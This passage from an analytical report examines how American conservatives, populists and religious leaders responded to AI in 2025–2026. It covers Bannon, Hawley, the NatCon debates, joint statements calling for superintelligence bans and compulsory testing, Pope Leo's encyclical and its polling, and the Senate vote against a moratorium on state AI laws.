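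Bannon's main concern is who controls the country, and he told Blaze Media that either the "tech bros" or the American people would run it. Hawley made a similar complaint, describing two decades of new technology as a one-way transfer of power from the public to the companies. His remedies included property rights in personal data and the repeal of Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Pope Leo's encyclical raises much the same objection about data, though Hawley's answer was to "let the people sue".

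The critics' objection to transhumanism is more religious. Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He then quoted the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley focused on the words "a few of us" and argued that people who want to overcome the body's limits will end up despising farmers and construction workers, who earn their living with their bodies. Bovard told the same conference that transhumanism came from "the pathetic boardrooms of hell".

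Bannon had used similar language that June on *War Room*, where he counted Musk, Altman and Amodei among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse". He said they were building AI for money, power and eternal life. Allen told Salon that he didn't think Bannon meant the horsemen literally. But when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, Allen thought he meant it more literally than Allen himself would.

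This argument depends heavily on guessing what developers believe. Plenty of people build AI for the salary or because the problems interest them, and Stokes, a Christian, writes that many in the field have no fondness for transhumanism. Hawley's answer was that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". But if the developers' beliefs don't matter, what remains is mostly the complaint about jobs and power.

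Bannon has come closer than Hawley to expressing the safety researchers' fear of losing control of AI. In closing remarks at NatCon, he said AI could have tremendous benefits but compared it to "a bottomless pit", with a downside that nobody understands. He later told Blaze Media "you can't unwind this". He also said "we are summoning the demon", a phrase Musk had used about AI in 2014.

In a single sentence of his speech, Hawley said the government should inspect all frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, to learn what the companies planned to build and deploy. The press release on the speech, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025), quotes him at length on transhumanism, jobs and children but omits that sentence. Safety researchers would have cared about this proposal most, but his staff evidently preferred to advertise other parts of the speech.

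### The fight at NatCon

Miller used the harshest language at the conference. On a panel called "AI and the American Soul", he urged populists to wage a holy war against AI developers. According to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*, he called them "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

Hours later, Miller took the microphone during another session and confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI to the military and other government agencies. Sankar had just argued in a speech that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers, whom this audience reveres. Miller told him that the AI industry had virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism. He described its people as globalist, secular and liberal, and said they wanted mass unemployment.

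Miller was arguing about who belongs to the group. If AI developers are traitors and apostates, a conservative has no reason to listen to Sankar on China or anything else. This could work well with an audience that already dislikes Silicon Valley, and nearly every speaker at the conference was suspicious of the industry. But a Christian programmer who shares Miller's worries about superintelligence hears himself called an apostate, and it is hard to compromise on an inspection law with people after calling them traitors to the species.

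Other critics were more open to the technology. Bovard said conservatives should not "cower in a Luddite crouch". She supports AI in health care, transportation and data analysis, but objects when it replaces human knowledge, relationships or craft. Brad Littlejohn, who wrote the WORLD article, pointed out that a person can denounce a company's business model or ideology without denouncing the technology.

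The mood at NatCon was a poor guide to who had power in Washington. On the day Hawley spoke, Trump hosted two dozen technology leaders for dinner at the White House, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seated next to him.

### The conservative case for building fast

Many conservatives want AI to develop quickly, and they have as good a claim to be insiders as Bannon does. David Sacks, a technology investor, helped design the Trump administration's AI policy. Dean Ball was the lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan. Sankar made his case at the critics' conference, and Stokes made his in a magazine founded by the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who has signed a call to ban superintelligence. The America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank aligned with Trump, announced a $10 million, three-year program called "Winning the AI Race". Republicans who look to people they trust for views on AI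 will therefore hear both sides, as evangelicals did on climate change in 2006.

Their best-known argument is about China. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that Johnson supported some guardrails but thought companies, not Congress, should police safety. People who fear the Chinese Communist Party and think AI will decide which country dominates the century might reasonably accept a good deal of risk to have America build it first, even if they doubt that AI is safe.

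The critics have two answers to the argument that the United States must race China. Toscano said at NatCon that beating China was not worth sacrificing a happier future for America's children. Bannon would rather take China out of the race by denying it American chips and technology, then turn to regulation at home. If that worked, the United States could slow down without falling behind. But the plan depends on effective export controls, and Bannon himself complains that chips reach China on the black market. The argument for racing also assumes that someone can control a superintelligent system. If nobody can, it makes little difference which country builds it first.

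The administration argues that AI will probably create many new jobs. Hawley asked what those jobs would be, and suggested sweeping the floors of data centers. Stokes thinks the heads of AI companies exaggerate how many jobs they will eliminate, because investors will pay more for a company that might capture the whole world's wages. Yet he writes that his own startup no longer hires junior programmers, since AI does their work. He is more convincing on the executives' motives than on the outlook for young programmers.

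Distrust of regulators may matter most to the conservatives whom Bannon hopes to win over. Stokes argues that the largest AI companies play up the dangers so that the government will treat them as the only safe developers, and he would rather have AI that anyone can run and modify on a laptop. He also complains that a small group of people, with values most conservatives don't share, decides which answers a chatbot is trained to give. Sacks made a related charge in March 2026, calling Humans First "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. A Republican who shares these suspicions will notice that any agency with the power to approve AI models will one day answer to a Democratic president.

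That is a serious objection to a licensing system. It is weaker against narrower rules, such as requiring outside experts to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because that question has little to do with politics.

Ball, who supports fast development, told a NatCon panel that "the bright future I envision is fragile" and that a tiny error could send the country badly wrong. Like Bannon, he thinks a great deal could go wrong, but the plan he helped to write treats falling behind as one of the main dangers.

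### Three joint statements

Between October 2025 and May 2026, right-populists put their names to three public demands about AI.

| | Superintelligence statement | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Humans First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Organizer | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | FLI | Humans First |
| Main demand | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | The same, with 32 other principles | An executive order making tests and government approval compulsory for the most powerful models |
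| Signers include | Bannon, Beck, Johnnie Moore, Susan Rice, Geoffrey Hinton | Bannon, Beck, Miller, Moore, Rice | Bannon, Kremer, Miller, about three dozen church leaders |

The signers of the first statement do not explain who would decide whether scientists agree, or how a government would stop a company that carried on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

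The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out of a closed meeting in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The Verge reports that about 90 people attended, including church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives, and that none of them knew in advance who else was coming. The declaration covers every complaint that Hawley and Bannon had made. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown. It also calls for companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release, and for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It opposes legal personhood for AI.

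The declaration has 33 principles, so a signer can care deeply about three and hardly at all about the rest. The Project Liberty Institute signed while noting that some of the provisions on liability and competition still needed work. It is therefore risky to assume that every signer supports banning superintelligence. Signing the October statement is better evidence of support for a ban, because that statement asks for nothing else.

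The Humans First letter is narrower. Its more than 60 signers told Trump that the most powerful AI systems could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. These are mainly dangers of misuse, and in the passages that news outlets quoted, the signers did not call for a ban on superintelligence. They compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls strictly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for security reviews. The signers wanted to make testing compulsory and let the government refuse approval, which was a more definite request than the other two groups had made.

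The signers included Jason Van Beek of FLI and Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a right-wing political committee, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Pastors also signed, and the call for compulsory approval went further than the evangelical letter to the "AI President" a year earlier, whose signers had asked Trump only for an advisory council. Both groups of signers flattered Trump, and the later group described compulsory approval as the sort of strong leadership he had always shown.

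The White House had been moving the other way. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the prevailing view there was that America would win the AI race with light regulation and by striking down most state AI laws. Even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. In WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, doubted that the letter alone would change anything. But he said a coalition with money and access to church groups could build pressure from the local level up.

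A later executive order gave the signers part of what they had asked for. Blaze Media reports that it set up a classified process to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, and gave the government 30 days with each one before its developer shares it more widely. However, developers choose whether to submit their models, while the letter's main point was that they should be compelled to.

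### Where Humans First came from

Staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) helped to found Humans First. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that CAIS incubated the group and gave it an initial loan. The group's founders first presented it as nonpartisan, with Kremer leading a coalition on the right and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, leading one on the left. By May 2026 Humans First described itself as a conservative social movement.

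Other conservative outlets besides The Dossier also objected. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused the group of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to set up protests against data centers. The Washington Examiner asked in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) whether Kremer was, knowingly or not, the conservative face of a campaign begun by effective altruists, whose movement aims to do as much good as possible and has long supported AI safety work. Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy at CAIS, said in a personal capacity that the group fit the center's mission and that he did not want an elite to "make all these decisions".

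The accusation does much less damage to Bannon than to Humans First, because he was attacking AI executives on the air at least six months before the group incorporated. Humans First has also drawn on his audience. Spitfire News reports that when the group held nine town halls in one month, Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*.

### Dangerous AI or powerful billionaires

Stokes claims that much of the opposition to AI companies comes from people who despise Sam Altman but have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. In his view, critics on the right and the left talk about water, electricity and jobs because they want to reduce billionaires' power.

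Stokes's best example is Bannon's readiness to tell reporters that data centers are draining aquifers. Stokes says American golf courses use about 30 times as much water as all the country's data centers, and a critic who mainly wanted to reduce the danger from AI would have little reason to use such a weak argument. Salon suggests a more personal explanation. Bannon and Musk have long competed for influence over Trump, and Bannon had called for the government to nationalize Musk's company SpaceX, so his criticism of AI may be part of the same feud.

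Only some of Bannon's complaints about the AI companies depend on who owns them. If Altman and Musk sold their companies to people he trusted, his complaint about oligarchs would go away, but his complaint about the "bottomless pit" would remain. He sometimes makes both together, as when he followed the remark about the pit by saying he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. But a feud with Musk does not easily explain his support for the superintelligence ban he signed or the compulsory tests he wanted from Trump, since both would apply to every developer.

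Compulsory inspections could satisfy people who resent Meta and people who fear an uncontrollable machine, as well as readers of the encyclical. Other remedies would divide the first two groups. Nationalizing an AI company would take it from a billionaire but wouldn't make its systems easier to control. Giving everyone powerful AI on a laptop, as Stokes would like, would end the largest companies' control of the technology, but it could also help more people make biological weapons, which the Humans First signers fear. A movement motivated only by dislike of billionaires might accept either remedy.

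The critics can fairly reply that distrust of AI companies is a safety argument. Much of what the public knows about a model's dangers comes from the company that sells it, so it matters whether its executives are honest and whom they answer to. Few people could inspect a model themselves, but they have good reason to want inspectors who are independent of the company, as they do with aircraft.

### Whether Bannon drives Democrats away

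Bannon's support for AI regulation could turn some Democrats against it through out-party cues. A Democrat who hears that Bannon wants AI regulated may decide that regulation is a right-wing cause, just as some Republicans dismissed climate change after hearing about it from Al Gore. Democrats may find Kremer even harder to accept, because she helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol.

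Leaders on the left have so far been willing to appear beside these critics. On September 15, 2026, FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Bannon took the stage after Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed both FLI statements with Bannon. The American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America also signed the declaration.

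This shows that Bannon's name did not scare off everyone on the left, but it is weak evidence about ordinary Democrats. The photographs and lists of signatories leave out anyone who refused to share a stage with him or declined to sign. Politicians and union leaders are also used to working with opponents for a limited purpose, while a voter may simply react to his name. The climate research offers some encouragement, since Democrats in one experiment found a correction about climate science most persuasive when it came from Republicans. But the experiment tested Republicans in general, and Democrats may respond differently to Bannon because he ran Trump's 2016 campaign.

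Organizers can try to avoid the problem by having speakers address separate audiences, with Sanders talking to progressives and Bannon to *War Room* listeners, but news coverage makes that difficult. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) put Bannon and Beck ahead of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists. A Democrat skimming the headlines could easily have taken the statement for a right-wing project. Republicans might have taken the assembly, where Sanders called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing", for a left-wing one.

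Sanders and Bannon also want different policies. Both told the assembly that technology companies had too much power, but Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party that same day. Sanders was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, but Bannon said Congress would take too long and that "this is going to have to be executive action". A Republican member of Congress who took Bannon's advice would have a reason to press the White House, but not necessarily to vote for the Sanders bill.

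## How American conservatives received the pope's warnings

Pope Leo had been quarreling publicly with Donald Trump over the war with Iran for weeks before he published his encyclical on AI in May 2026. The quarrel changed many Republicans' view of the pope, so many conservatives had already taken sides between him and the president when they heard his warnings about AI.

### The quarrel over Iran

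Leo had already criticized American policy in October 2025, when he expressed concern about the "inhuman" treatment of immigrants in the United States (America Magazine, 2026). The dispute became personal the following April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo XIV is popular with Pa. Democrats after feud with Trump*. Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran's leaders did not open the Strait of Hormuz, and within hours Leo called his words "truly unacceptable". Days later Trump posted that the pope was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy", and claimed that Leo was elected pope because Trump had been elected president. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, said the pope should "be careful" when talking about religion. Leo replied that he had "no fear of the Trump administration".

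Around the same time, Trump posted and then deleted an AI-generated picture of himself in robes, healing a sick man. YouGov found that 49% of Republicans disliked or hated the picture and 27% liked it, so many Republicans were willing to fault Trump on a religious matter.

Republicans were much less willing to side with the pope on the war. YouGov showed people three of Leo's recent remarks, including one that mutual threats do not build peace, and more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each. But when YouGov asked whom they agreed with more about the war, 10% of Republicans chose Leo and 66% chose Trump and Vance. Republicans could accept the pope's principles and still back Trump when those principles counted against his policy. The same could easily happen with AI, because Republicans would find it much harder to agree that Trump is wrong to encourage faster development than to agree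 that machines should serve people.

### Leo's standing among Catholics

The best measure of how Catholics see Leo comes from the Pew Research Center, which asked them the same question in August 2025 and again from May 26 to June 1, 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* that the share of Catholic Republicans who viewed him favorably fell from 84% to 72%, while the share who viewed him unfavorably rose from 6% to 22%. Favorable views among Catholic Democrats fell from 89% to 84%. Each group includes independents who lean toward that party.

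Pew's second survey included 1,848 Catholics. A little under half were Republicans, which implies a margin of error of about 5 points for that group. The 12-point fall among Republicans is too large to be sampling error, but the 5-point fall among Democrats could be chance.

PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* has similar results for 2026, with 67% of Catholic Republicans and 79% of Catholic Democrats viewing Leo favorably. At about the same point in Francis's papacy, in 2015, PRRI found that 90% of Catholic Republicans and 95% of Catholic Democrats viewed him favorably. Just before Francis's death, according to America Magazine, 69% of Republican-leaning Catholics and 88% of Democratic-leaning ones approved of him. By June 2026, Leo's support among Catholic Republicans had fallen to about the same level as Francis's at the end of his papacy,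 but in less than one year rather than about ten.

Most of the decline in Leo's favorability probably happened in 2026. Catholic World Report's *Poll* (2025) described a December 2025 survey in which 70% of Catholic voters viewed him favorably and only 4% unfavorably, with small differences between the parties. By then he had criticized the treatment of immigrants, apparently without much damage to his popularity. The survey offered a neutral answer, which many people chose, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Pew's.

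Pew also asked Catholics whether Leo or Trump had been too critical of the other. Among Catholic Republicans, 28% said only Leo had been, 21% said only Trump had, and 11% said both had. The other 40% called neither man too critical. Some of them had never heard of Leo or had no opinion, but others may have been avoiding a choice between church and party. Among Catholic Democrats, 68% said only Trump had been too critical.

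Leo is most popular with the Catholics most likely to hear about his encyclical in church. Among those who attend Mass at least weekly, 85% view him favorably, compared with 73% of those who seldom or never go. These figures cover Catholics of all parties, so they don't show how churchgoing Republicans feel about him.

### Leo's standing among other Republicans

Most Republicans are not Catholic, and Republicans as a group viewed Leo much less favorably. In YouGov's April poll, his net favorability (the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one) was -13 among all Republicans and +76 among Democrats. It was -27 among Republicans who called themselves supporters of MAGA, Trump's political movement, and +14 among other Republicans.

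In YouGov's poll, Catholic Republicans gave Leo a net rating of +15 and Trump +71. Pew's June figures for Catholic Republicans work out to +50 for Leo. YouGov polled right after a week of insults, and its estimate is rough because an ordinary national poll includes few Catholic Republicans. Pew also counted independents who lean Republican, who may be less attached to Trump.

Republicans and Democrats at first held similar views of Leo. Zeale, a news site, reported an early poll in which 42% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats viewed him favorably, and at least 40% of each party did not know enough to say. That means at most 18% of Republicans viewed him unfavorably. In August 2026, the Inquirer, the *New York Times* and Siena University polled likely voters in Pennsylvania and got very different results.

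| Group and date | Republicans favorable | Democrats favorable | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholics** | | | |
| On Francis, 2015 (PRRI) | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| On Francis, just before his death | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| On Leo, August 2025 (Pew) | 84% | 89% | 5 points |
| On Leo, June 2026 (Pew) | 72% | 84% | 12 points |
| **General public** | | | |
| On Leo, early in his papacy | 42% | 48% | 6 points |
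| On Leo, Pennsylvania, August 2026 | 40% | 75% | 35 points |

Leo was about as popular with Pennsylvania's Republicans as he had been with Republicans nationally at the start, but 37% of the Pennsylvania Republicans viewed him unfavorably. Many Republicans who had no opinion of Leo seem to have formed a bad one, while Democrats who had no opinion seem to have formed a good one. The comparison is only approximate, because one poll surveyed likely voters in a single state and the other surveyed adults across the country. Don Levy, who supervises Siena's political polls, thought the Republicans' dislike probably began with the dispute over Iran.

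None of these questions was about AI. YouGov's April poll came a month before the encyclical, and Pew began its second survey the day after the Vatican released it, when few people could have read it. The polls therefore measure how Americans felt about a pope who had criticized their president's war, and a Republican who thought Leo was naive about Iran might still agree with him about AI.

A later poll came closer to measuring reactions to the teaching. *The Economist* and YouGov surveyed 1,604 adults from May 29 to June 1. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reports that the poll included statements adapted from Leo and from AI leaders and critics, without naming the speakers. It found that 83% agreed with Leo that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Scanlon's *Poll* adds that 61% agreed that AI can do good as long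 as human dignity is protected. The 83% must include many Republicans.

Scanlon describes these people as agreeing with the pope, but they did not know the words were his. The result shows that some of his ideas are popular, but not whether his name would have helped or hurt them. Both statements are also mild, since neither is a call to slow down or regulate AI. In the same poll, Leo's net favorability among all Americans was +37, up from +32 in April, so the encyclical had not made him less popular overall.

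### What conservatives praised

Vance was the most senior Republican to welcome *Magnifica Humanitas*. He called it "very profound" and what one would hope for from a church leader, though he said he had read only "bits and pieces" and some summaries (National Catholic Reporter, 2026). Only weeks earlier he had told the pope to be careful, so a Republican could evidently reject Leo's view of the war and still praise his letter on AI.

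The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, welcomed the encyclical the day after its release. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Pope’s Encyclical*, wrote that the America First movement shared the Vatican's commitment to AI that serves individuals. Thayer also credited the Trump administration with leading on both development and oversight, and wanted America to remain the global leader in AI. Thayer did not mention Leo's criticism of the race for commercial and geopolitical dominance.

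Jay Richards, a Catholic and a vice president of the Heritage Foundation, endorsed the letter in more detail in *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Richards, 2026), published by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. He most admired the letter's critique of transhumanism, especially the claim that human limits make love and growth possible. He also agreed that a computer can imitate intelligence without understanding anything.

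Richards placed Leo between utopians who expect AI to bring riches or immortality and "doomers" who see a threat to human existence that must be stopped. That is a defensible reading of the encyclical, but it would put people who fear losing control of AI among the doomers. A Heritage reader could finish the article with a higher opinion of the pope and a lower one of AI safety researchers.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) went further, arguing that the Church and the populist right share a framework on AI. Its author, Devan Patel, was one of ten Americans at the launch. He cited a 2025 interview in which Vance said that the Church, unlike the American government, could offer moral guidance on AI. Patel also wrote that both sides distrust transhumanism, want to protect children and meaningful work, and dislike Chinese-style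 surveillance. He conceded that Leo and Trump differ on military AI, and that Leo's worries about concentrated wealth "sit uneasily" with deregulation that has benefited technology executives.

Patel's comparison works well for the populists, since Hawley had made nearly all of these complaints at NatCon, but less well for the president. The two disagreements Patel concedes are about weapons and corporate power, which take up much of what Leo wrote on AI. Patel also runs a firm that advises clients on dealings between Washington, Silicon Valley and Rome, so he has a professional interest in finding them compatible.

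Peter Wolfgang, who runs a conservative family-policy group in Connecticut, agreed with Leo in a more personal way. He wrote in *Pope Leo* (Wolfgang, 2026) that the pope's warning about disinformation reminded him of the controversy over Hunter Biden's laptop, and that the passage on the biases of AI's makers reminded him of censorship of the right. He doubted that the pope had either example in mind. Wolfgang's response shows how an in-group messenger can connect a pope's general teaching to grievances the audience already has.

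### Disagreement about AI itself

David Sacks praised Leo's attention to human dignity but rejected government control of AI. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, quotes him asking how to stop officials from using such power to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". He called this "the real alignment problem". Leo worries in paragraph 107 about a few people choosing an AI system's values, and Sacks worries about a few people in government doing so.

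Despite his praise, Richards shared some of this concern. He thought large companies would help write the rules and use them to shut out smaller competitors, further concentrating power. He also appealed to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself, and argued that centralized global regulation would become a tool of the powerful. This objection comes from the pope's own tradition, so it may trouble Catholics more than a reference to Orwell. But it counts mainly against global regulation. Subsidiarity also allows higher authorities to act when smaller ones cannot cope, and a parish or town lacks the means to inspect a frontier model.

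*The Grand Humbling*, an article in Christopher Hale's pro-Leo newsletter *Letters from Leo*, collects the first week's reactions. It quotes Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan but had since left the administration and become a critic of it. Ball expects AI to be "a kind of grand humbling for humanity" because machines will surpass humans at the kinds of thinking people value most. He accused Leo of avoiding this prospect by insisting that AI cannot "really" do various things. He also disliked seeing the Church act as a European-style advocate of regulation.

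Ball complained first that Leo underestimates AI. Many safety researchers could agree with that, although Ball drew a different conclusion from it. Hale answered that Leo spends most of the letter on the questions of human meaning that Ball accuses him of dodging. The two sides seem to be addressing different points, since Leo can be right that a machine has no inner life while Ball is right that its abilities will shake people's confidence in their own importance.

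Other conservatives thought Leo had been too easy on the technology. In *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, published in First Things, a conservative Catholic living in Silicon Valley praised the passage on what AI lacks but was dismayed by the next paragraph, where Leo says that artificial imitations of advice, friendship and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful". The writer was thinking of people whom chatbots had drawn into dependence, psychosis or suicide, and wanted the pope to forbid Catholics to treat a machine as a person.

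Some critics found Leo too moderate. Matthew Walther, editor of the Catholic magazine *The Lamp*, called AI "unambiguously evil" in *The New York Times* and thought the Church should resist it outright. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast recalled that many people on the religious right had wanted the pope to call for a "Butlerian jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

Conservatives who disliked Leo's teaching on AI wanted opposite things. Sacks wanted less government control than Leo did, while Walther wanted more resistance. A Republican who followed all of them would not have found a single party line, as they might have on climate change.

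### Disagreement about the rest of the letter

In *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, Daniel McCarthy, editor of the conservative journal *Modern Age*, agreed with almost everything Leo wrote about AI. He accepted that a few executives hold too much power, that machines do no moral thinking, and that technology companies should not write their own rules. But he objected to the politics around these claims, complaining that Leo relied on the United Nations, wrote in the language of 20th-century liberalism and included global warming on an "ideological checklist".

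McCarthy thought that only a strong, elected president could act fast enough to govern AI, and that Leo should therefore have written for Trump and his voters. McCarthy wants regulation to succeed, and this advice supports the worry that a broad letter loses conservative readers. But the Iran dispute was only weeks old, and different wording probably would not have won Trump over.

The First Things essay also found too many progressive concerns in the letter, such as data "colonialism", the environmental cost of data centers and the pay of African workers who label data. The writer accepted that many of these problems were real but considered them secondary. Like Walther, the writer disliked seeing Christopher Olah of Anthropic beside the pope, and thought Silicon Valley would be delighted with the Church's approval.

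Catholic broadcasters' complaints were more theological. Raymond Arroyo, a Fox News contributor who hosts a program on the Catholic network EWTN, objected that Leo rarely mentioned sin. In the Faith & Reason Institute's *Who Controls AI?*, he and two other commentators asked whether the Church was embracing a vision of global governance and social engineering. They also questioned Leo's treatment of just war theory, the Catholic teaching on when a war can be moral.

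In the encyclical, Leo called just war theory "outdated" during an American war he had already condemned. Vance avoided a direct clash by answering that new military technology meant the doctrine needed updating. The conservative theologian Larry Chapp defended Leo on this point. According to Catholic Outlook's *Receiving Magnifica Humanitas*, Chapp argued that AI-driven warfare without states had removed the conditions the classical theory assumed.

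Interior Secretary Doug Burgum questioned whether the pope should be discussing technology. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Reignites Feud With the Pope*, an article hostile to Burgum, quotes him as saying he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of the pope's role. Jeb Bush had raised much the same objection about economic policy in 2015. Burgum gave the interview on the morning after the letter's release, and Vance praised the letter that evening.

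### A hit with progressives

The encyclical was also unusually popular online. The Instagram account Saint Hoax told its more than 3 million followers "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)", according to an Associated Press story carried by WTTW News. An X user joked that the pope's talk of AI and the Tower of Babel was driving out their atheism. Isabel Thurston, a 27-year-old Catholic comedian from Boston, posted a video of herself and a friend studying the letter over margaritas, and it passed 3 million views.

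Some progressives read the encyclical as an answer to Trump. The LPE Project's *American Reflections on Magnifica Humanitas* opens by contrasting the two best-known American leaders: the pope, who prays for peace and promotes the best uses of AI, and Trump, who starts wars and speeds AI up. A conservative who first learned of the encyclical from that article, or from a post about a "woke pope", would have had reason to think it sided with progressives.

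Wolfgang mocked a right-leaning commentator who had thought the encyclical was bad because "the wrong people like it". This is a clear case of out-party cue taking, since the objection has nothing to do with the text. But it is only one case, and Wolfgang published his rebuke on a conservative Catholic site. The other critics gave their own reasons, and some of them would have objected to the UN or to regulation no matter who had shared the letter on Instagram.

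Trump had probably already done more to mark Leo as a political opponent than progressive fans did. MAGA Republicans viewed Leo unfavorably in April, before the encyclical was published. Much of the online enthusiasm also came from young people who felt that political leaders were ignoring AI, a complaint that *War Room* listeners could share.

### The quarrel reaches AI

In September 2026 Leo and Trump disagreed openly about AI. Trump had called concerns about its safety a "HOAX" and a "SICK conspiracy". On the flight from France where he said he was not "in panic mode", Leo also said that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" made up for financial or other gain, as Winfield reported in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. Leo attributed the accusation only to "some", but the headline named Trump.

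The White House then narrowed Trump's claim. An official told Lotz (2026, *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims*) that the hoax was Democrats' use of concern about AI to score points before the midterm elections. Under that version, a Republican could worry about AI without contradicting Trump, but the worry might be less attractive to Republicans because the official had described it as something Democrats were exploiting.

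On the same flight, Leo criticized Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, by name for opposing limits and government regulation, though he mentioned that the company had released software to help secure AI agents. Bannon's listeners would probably have liked that criticism more than anything Leo had said about Iran.

Some commentators thought the quarrel hurt Trump more than Leo. Catholics voted for Democrats by 50% to 49% in the November congressional elections, according to an NBC News exit poll, after a majority had backed Trump in 2024. Raw Story's *Trump’s fight with Pope Leo blew up in spectacular fashion* (2026) reports Hale's view that the feud had hurt Republicans. Trump's approval among Catholics had already fallen from 47% at the start of his second term to 30% in October 2026 (Scanlon, *Pew*, 2026).

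The feud may have contributed to this, but the war and inflation had made Trump unpopular with Americans generally. The vote is even weaker evidence of Catholics' views on AI, since those who left the Republicans over prices or Iran may have had no view on it.

### How far this repeats 2015

Leo lost support among conservatives over a war, before his letter on AI. Francis had also lost their support, but he lost credibility on climate change while speaking about it. Conservatives who disliked Leo therefore had less reason to disbelieve him about AI in particular, though many people do not separate their view of a speaker from their view of a subject.

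Conservative leaders were also more divided than in 2015, when a Catholic Republican who looked to party figures for guidance mostly heard reasons to set Francis's letter aside. In 2026 the same person could hear Vance call Leo's letter profound, Richards praise its account of human nature and McCarthy agree that technology companies needed a higher authority. Unlike many of Francis's critics, Leo's leading critics did not deny the problem. Even Sacks accepted Leo's concern for human dignity, and Ball thought AI would change the world more than Leo had admitted.

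This agreement was weakest where Leo asked governments to act. In their responses to the letter, Vance, Thayer and Richards welcomed its moral claims but did not endorse slowing AI development, and Richards warned against the kind of regulation it might inspire. McCarthy wanted regulation but wanted Trump in charge of it. A reader who took cues from these men could easily come to dislike transhumanism and still oppose any new limits on AI companies.

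Trump's position may matter more than all of theirs. Few Republicans sided with the pope over Trump on Iran, even though they had agreed with much of what the pope said. By late September reporters were presenting AI as a similar choice. Republicans could still quote Leo on human dignity and point to the vice president's praise, but quoting him on slowing down would mean contradicting the president.

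## Religious and populist pressure on Republican lawmakers

Republican senators had already opposed the White House on AI once, almost a year before the encyclical. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill, and Steve Bannon claimed credit. If he deserved it, a messenger can affect the law without changing many voters' minds.

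### The ten-year moratorium

The ban was a form of preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. Supporters called it a moratorium because it would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, supposedly while Congress wrote national ones. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Technology companies did not want to follow 50 sets of rules, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and others. David Sacks also backed it.

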